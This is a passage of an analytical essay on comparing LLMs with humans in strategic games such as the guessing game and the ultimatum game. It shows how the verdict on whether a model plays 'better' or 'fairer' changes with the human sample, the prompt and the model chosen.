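In a small group, a player's own guess also moves the average. With $n$ players and an average of $m$ among the others, the guess that hits the target exactly is

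$$x = \frac{2(n-1)m}{3n-2}.$$

For 18 players whose opponents average 36.7, this gives 24.0 instead of 24.5, so the simpler figure is close enough here.

Choosing 0 does badly even among the theorists, because any guess between 0 and 23 is closer to their target. An agent that plays the equilibrium therefore plays poorly against all five groups, although its guess is closer to the best guess for theorists than to the best guess for students.

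These samples also differ in how the experiments were run. The students had a short laboratory session, while readers had one to two weeks to think and could win a much larger prize, such as two business-class return tickets to New York or Chicago. The *Financial Times* also explained the rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number, which may have encouraged low guesses. The gap of almost seven points between the readers of two business newspapers may therefore be partly due to the instructions. Researchers can attribute a change of verdict to the population only if the samples followed the same protocol.

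### Re-scoring five models

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs play 16 versions of the guessing game taken from earlier human experiments. Each model answered 50 times per version. The table shows how far each model's average guess in the version based on Nagel's students was from the best guess for each of four groups of people.

| Model | Average guess | Students | *Expansión* readers | *Financial Times* readers | Theorists |
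|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 21.7 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o mini is the best of the five against students and the worst against theorists. Claude is best against *Expansión* readers, and Gemini is best against the other two groups. A ranking based on any one of these samples would misrepresent the models' general ability at the game.

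We can also ask when a model's guess is better than the average human guess. An average of $m$ is always $m/3$ away from its own target, so a guess $x$ is closer to that target when

$$x < m < 3x.$$

GPT-4o's 22.0 is therefore better than the average guess in any group that averages between 22 and 66. The students are in that range and the *Spektrum* readers are just inside it, but the *Financial Times* readers and the theorists are outside it. Claude's range is 16 to 49, which includes all five groups, and Llama's is 3 to 8, which includes none.

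This calculation has two limits. It uses averages, which don't show how much individual guesses vary, so a study with the raw data should score each guess separately. The prompt also told the models that they were playing undergraduates, and they might have guessed lower if it had told them they were playing newspaper readers.

### Experts and lay people

Alekseenko and colleagues also ran versions that avoid the second problem. They replicated an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), which gave the same game to first-year economics students and to researchers attending conferences. The prompt told the models which group they were playing, so they could adjust to that group. The table shows the game with 18 players.

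| Player | Guess against students | Distance from best guess (19.5) | Guess against conference audience | Distance from best guess (12.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in that group | 29.3 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 6.6 | 20.5 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 11.9 |

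All five models came closer to the best guess than the students' average did. Only Claude and Gemini came closer than the conference audience's average. Against that audience, the two GPT models guessed too high, and Llama guessed too low, almost at the equilibrium.

Alekseenko and colleagues treat a lower guess as more sophisticated and conclude that the models are systematically more sophisticated than people. In six versions of the game with known human averages, 27 of the 30 comparisons support this. But both GPT models guessed higher than the conference audience in the 18-player game. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the researchers said the models were more strategic than even expert participants. The researchers' own data don't support that statement for the two GPT models.

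The evidence that the GPT models were *less* strategic than the experts is weak too. The significance tests treat the human average as exact, but it is an estimate from a limited sample. If the audience sample had 50 people with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of its average would be 2.8, larger than the gap for GPT-4o (1.5) or GPT-4o mini (2.6). The paper also describes this audience as economists and psychologists in one place and as game theorists in another, so it isn't clear which experts the models were compared with.

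The two-player version is an exception. The target is a third of the sum of the two guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess, so choosing 0 never loses and is not a mistake against any human sample. But the comparison with people still depends on the sample, since 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audience chose 0.

None of the models' explanations identified this. Llama's average guess was 0.9 against the conference audience but 18.7 against students. Guessing higher against less sophisticated opponents makes sense in a large group, but in a two-player game it only gives the opponent a chance to win. An agent can therefore adjust to its opponents without understanding when their sophistication should affect its choice.

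Professional players are another possible expert sample, but their skill doesn't always produce equilibrium play. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass, and theory predicts that the first player will claim it immediately. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which stronger chess players exploited weaker players' departures from the equilibrium. They also cite a 2011 study that found no link between claiming early and the ability to reason backwards from the end of a game. So an agent that passes isn't necessarily a worse player than an expert.

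For some uses, experts are the only sensible comparison. A government considering an LLM as an adviser, for example, needs a comparison with national-security experts far more than one with students. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had such experts and LLMs respond to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. Running the same crisis with lay players would show whether LLMs differ in these actions from people in general or only from experts.

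### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Lu concludes that LLMs reason less deeply than people, the opposite of what Alekseenko and colleagues concluded. In her study, nine older LLMs, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the guessing game with one another 150 times. One model never completed a game. The other eight models' average guesses, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 38.9 for GPT-3.5 to 59.5 for Llama 2.

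The choice of human sample can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used the average of 36.7 from Nagel's students. Differences in the models and prompts are more likely explanations. Lu's verdict would also be the same with any of the other human samples, because all eight models guessed higher than the students, and every group of readers and the theorists had lower averages than the students.

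Alekseenko and colleagues provide good evidence for the effect of the model because they gave the same prompts to Llama models of five sizes.

| People and their average guess | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 36.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Grosskopf and Nagel's students, 29.3 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 29.4 |
| Conference audience, 19.0 | 63.6 | 44.5 | 55.9 | 33.1 | 11.6 |

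The three smallest models guessed higher than people in every sample, as Lu's models did, but the largest guessed much lower than Nagel's students. Changing the model can therefore reverse the conclusion, even when the prompt and human sample stay the same.

The 70B model's results show that the choice of human sample also matters. The model guessed lower than one sample of students and higher than another, though both samples played in groups of about 18 with the same target. Depending on the sample used, a researcher could truthfully report that the model was either more strategic or less strategic than students. The 405B model guessed well below the first sample and level with the second.

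Changing the prompt had a smaller but still important effect. When the researchers rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's guess against Grosskopf and Nagel's students rose from 23.7 to 32.4, from below the human average to above it. When they described the game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, GPT-4o's guess against the conference audience fell from 20.5 to 7.6. The new wording alone changed the verdict on GPT-4o from less strategic than the experts to more strategic. The other models mostly kept their positions.

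Every prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model told it was as capable as a first-year student may have imitated a student instead of trying to win. Switching the group from students to researchers changed both the opponents and the model's assigned ability, so the data can't separate the two effects. Prompts that described the opponents without giving the model a role would separate them.

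Lu's models also faced different opponents, because they played one another. Their average guesses imply a target of about 32. Of the models, GPT-3.5 had the lowest average, came closest to the target and earned the most. The students' average of 36.7 would have been closer still, but the theorists' 17.2 would have been about 15 points too low. Against these models, deeper reasoning, measured by how low a player guesses, would have hurt a player.

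A full test of the disagreement would run old and new models with both prompts, with and without a description of the opponents, and score all the results against the same human samples. This would be cheap as long as the old models remain available, because it needs no new participants.

### Newer models against recorded human play

The models in both studies are out of date. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on recorded human games from the MobLab platform. In one task, the model saw the results of earlier rounds of the guessing game and chose a number for the next round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 tied for the highest win rate, at 17%. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%.

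Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is hard for current models. But the meaning of a win rate depends on the size of the group. In a group of five, 17% would be less than an equal share of the wins (20%), while in a group of twenty it would be more than three times an equal share (5%).

The ranking is easier to interpret, and it doesn't follow the models' general ability. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does. A possible reason comes from another task in the benchmark, in which the researchers asked for a first-round move and compared the answers with people's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same Wasserstein distance from people, 35.5. That would happen if both models always guessed 0, the equilibrium, and people guessed 35.5 on average, close to the average of Nagel's students. If so, these models can find the equilibrium,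 but they play it even when their opponents are people who don't.

This is an inference from summary figures, and the two tasks used different prompts. Another possible explanation is that the models start at 0 and adjust poorly in later rounds. Checking the individual guesses would show which is right. If the first explanation is right, these models would score better when compared with a sample of theorists, without any change in the models.

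### Fairness depends on which people

The same problem affects claims that LLMs are fairer or more cooperative than people. GPT-4 always offered half in the ultimatum game that Mei and colleagues gave it. Whether this is more than people offer depends on where the people live.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. An agent that always offers half would be far more generous than people in the society with the lowest average offer and slightly less generous than people in the society with the highest. Testing the claim that the agent is "fairer than humans" would therefore require specifying a society.

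The same offer might reflect generosity in one society and good bargaining in another, depending on which offers people there accept. Suppose a proposer has 100 points to divide and everyone accepts half. If 90% of people in one society also accept 25, offering 25 earns the proposer an average of 67.5 points. If only 40% accept 25 in another society, the same offer earns an average of 30. Offering half earns 50 in both, which is 17.5 points less than offering 25 in the first society and 20 points more in the second.

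Results from public goods games vary at least as much. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran these games with students in sixteen cities. When group members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions ranged from under a third of players' money in one city to about nine-tenths in another. In some cities, people often punished members who had contributed more than they did. An agent that contributed 60% would look selfish compared with one group of students and generous compared with another. All the participants were students, so limiting the human sample to students doesn't remove this variation.

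There is little evidence on whose behaviour LLMs resemble in games. Only two of the 30 comparisons by Alekseenko and colleagues found no significant difference between models and people at the 1% level, and both compared a GPT model with a conference audience. This hardly shows that the models behave like experts, since GPT-4o mini made almost the same guess against experts as against students.

The human game data in *BehaviorBench* come from more than 50 countries, but scoring a model against the whole pool can't show which country's players it resembles. The leading general-purpose models also varied less than people did, with a standard deviation between 0.53 and 0.70 of the human one, averaged over nine tasks, only three of which are games. Pooling the countries may explain some of this gap, because a model could match the spread within one country and still vary less than the whole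 pool. If the records include each player's country, researchers could test this by scoring the models against one country at a time.

### Averaging, choosing or reporting a range

Averaging samples that disagree gives the right answer in one narrow case, where an agent meets partners from both samples equally often and can't tell them apart. In the stag hunt, this agent faces an average cooperation rate of 70%. Cooperating then earns 7.0 and defecting 7.1, so defecting is slightly better.

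Averaging works there because the payoff changes in proportion to the cooperation rate, but it fails in the guessing game. Suppose an agent plays half its games with a group of students and half with a group of theorists. The average of the two best guesses is 18, which is 6.5 away from the target in both groups and would probably lose in both. The agent would do better to use the best guess for one group in every game, even though it would lose to the other group.

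The result also depends on how the groups of human players are weighted. *Expansión* readers supplied almost half of the newspaper entries, partly because the paper advertised the game on its front page for several days. A pooled average therefore gives them the most weight, though their number of entries is unrelated to how likely an agent is to meet people like them.

When the population that the agent will meet is known, choosing that population is the better response. A shop whose agent will bargain with its customers should test it on those customers, and the behaviour of theorists is irrelevant. But the agent's presence can change how people play. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's three-player game, students guessed 23 on average against LLMs and 29 against other students, and the formula above gives best guesses of 13.1 and 16.6 for those averages. Practice may explain part of the difference,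 but a baseline from people playing each other could still give the wrong target.

Researchers also have to choose the human population before they see the scores. Otherwise, a developer could find a favourable sample for almost any of the models among the five groups in the guessing game.

For a general claim, such as "LLMs are more strategic than people", the only defensible report is a range of results across human samples, because no single population represents people in general. The samples should be listed in advance, since adding an unusual group afterwards can make any result look uncertain. Reporting each sample separately, as in "closer to the best guess than students, but not than conference audiences", is more useful than giving a minimum and a maximum, because readers can see which comparison applies to their own case.
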